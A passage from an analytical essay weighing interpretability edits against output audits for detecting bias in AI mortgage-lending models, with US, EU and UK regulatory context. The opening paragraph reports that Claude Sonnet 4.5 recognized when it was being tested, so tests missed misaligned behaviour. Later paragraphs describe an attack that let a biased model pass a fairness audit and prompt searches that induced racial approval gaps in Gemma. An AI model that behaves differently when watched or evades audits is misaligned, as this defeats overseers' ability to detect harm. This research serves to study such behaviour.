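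The team's main example is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. Anthropic's existing tests found no misaligned behaviour, because the model had become good at recognizing when it was being tested. Researchers built a direction for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The edit exposed a problem that the tests had missed, even though the researchers understood little about how the model recognized tests. The rise alone is not enough to show that the edit worked by reducing awareness, since steering can have side effects, and Google DeepMind describes ruling these out as a core difficulty.

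Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. The pragmatists partly agree, warning that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could pass a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects more broadly that demanding a visible payoff within ten years would have discouraged Newton and Darwin. That is a reason to fund basic research, but it has little bearing on whether a bank should use a particular edit today.

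The pragmatists are largely right about that decision. A well-run trial of the edit is better evidence about the edit than any account of what F represents. But causal knowledge becomes useful when conditions change. If the researcher knows that F responds only to names, she can predict that editing it will not help applicants whose group is apparent from a college or a club, and she can test the edit on such applicants before the bank relies on it. A successful trial doesn't justify telling the public that F caused the gap.

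### Whether to look inside the model at all

A bank could also ignore F. Tempest-Walters (2026), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, proposes detecting risks from patterns in a system's outputs, as John Snow traced cholera to contaminated water before anyone had identified the bacterium in it. A second language model would record what an expert asked, what the system recommended and why, and score the recommendation against the institution's policies and the available evidence. The records would also show when experts overrode the system. If the system's advice on one type of mortgage often scored badly, the bank could intervene without knowing the mechanism.

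The case for this approach is strongest where methods of explaining a model are unreliable. Tempest-Walters cites an attack on one popular method that reduced the apparent importance of race by 90%, which allowed a biased model to pass a fairness audit. But the proposal has had little testing. In a demonstration on 57 treatment plans for rheumatology patients, the scoring model gave the same policy score on two runs in 84% of cases and the same evidence score in 81%. These figures measure consistency, not accuracy, and Tempest-Walters leaves the link to real outcomes for later studies.

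The proposal can also miss bias. On a borderline application, both approval and refusal may comply with the bank's policy. If the model approves such applications under group-A names and refuses them under group-B names, every decision could receive a good score. Matched pairs would reveal the difference. Snow had to compare houses that already had different water suppliers, but a bank can submit the same application twice, changing only the name, and has little reason to give up that advantage.

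Tripathy and Buckmann take the opposite view and want internal tests as well as audits of outputs. In their mortgage experiment, the model made fair decisions but contained a direction that could change them. Regulators could require developers to show that adding the average difference between demographic groups to a model's activations does not systematically change its decisions.

Their best argument is that nobody can try every prompt. They had another language model search for instructions that would make Gemma's decisions unequal, and under the most effective one, Gemma approved 37.6% of applicants with White names and 10.0% of those with Black names. However, the two instructions that produced the largest gaps told Gemma to consider the applicant's name. The most effective instructions from the other two searches did not mention names, and they produced gaps of 7.8 and 1.8 percentage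 points. These results are good evidence that auditors should test outputs under more than one prompt, but weaker evidence for internal tests, because the researchers found all four gaps by looking at outputs.

The proposed requirement would also have to specify shifts the same size as those that names produce, and a comparison with control edits. Even then, a model could pass because the auditors chose the wrong direction. Internal tests are therefore most useful for deciding where to look for gaps in outputs. Passing them should not excuse a gap that auditors have already measured.

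Current rules mostly cover how people are treated and how organizations look for bias. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race or sex, among other grounds. The data provisions in Article 10 of the EU's AI Act call for appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate possible biases. In a 2022 discussion paper, which is not a rule, the Bank of England and two other UK regulators endorsed the aims of making AI appropriately transparent and explainable and having firms consider fairness. None of these aims requires a lender to identify the feature responsible for a gap before correcting the gap.
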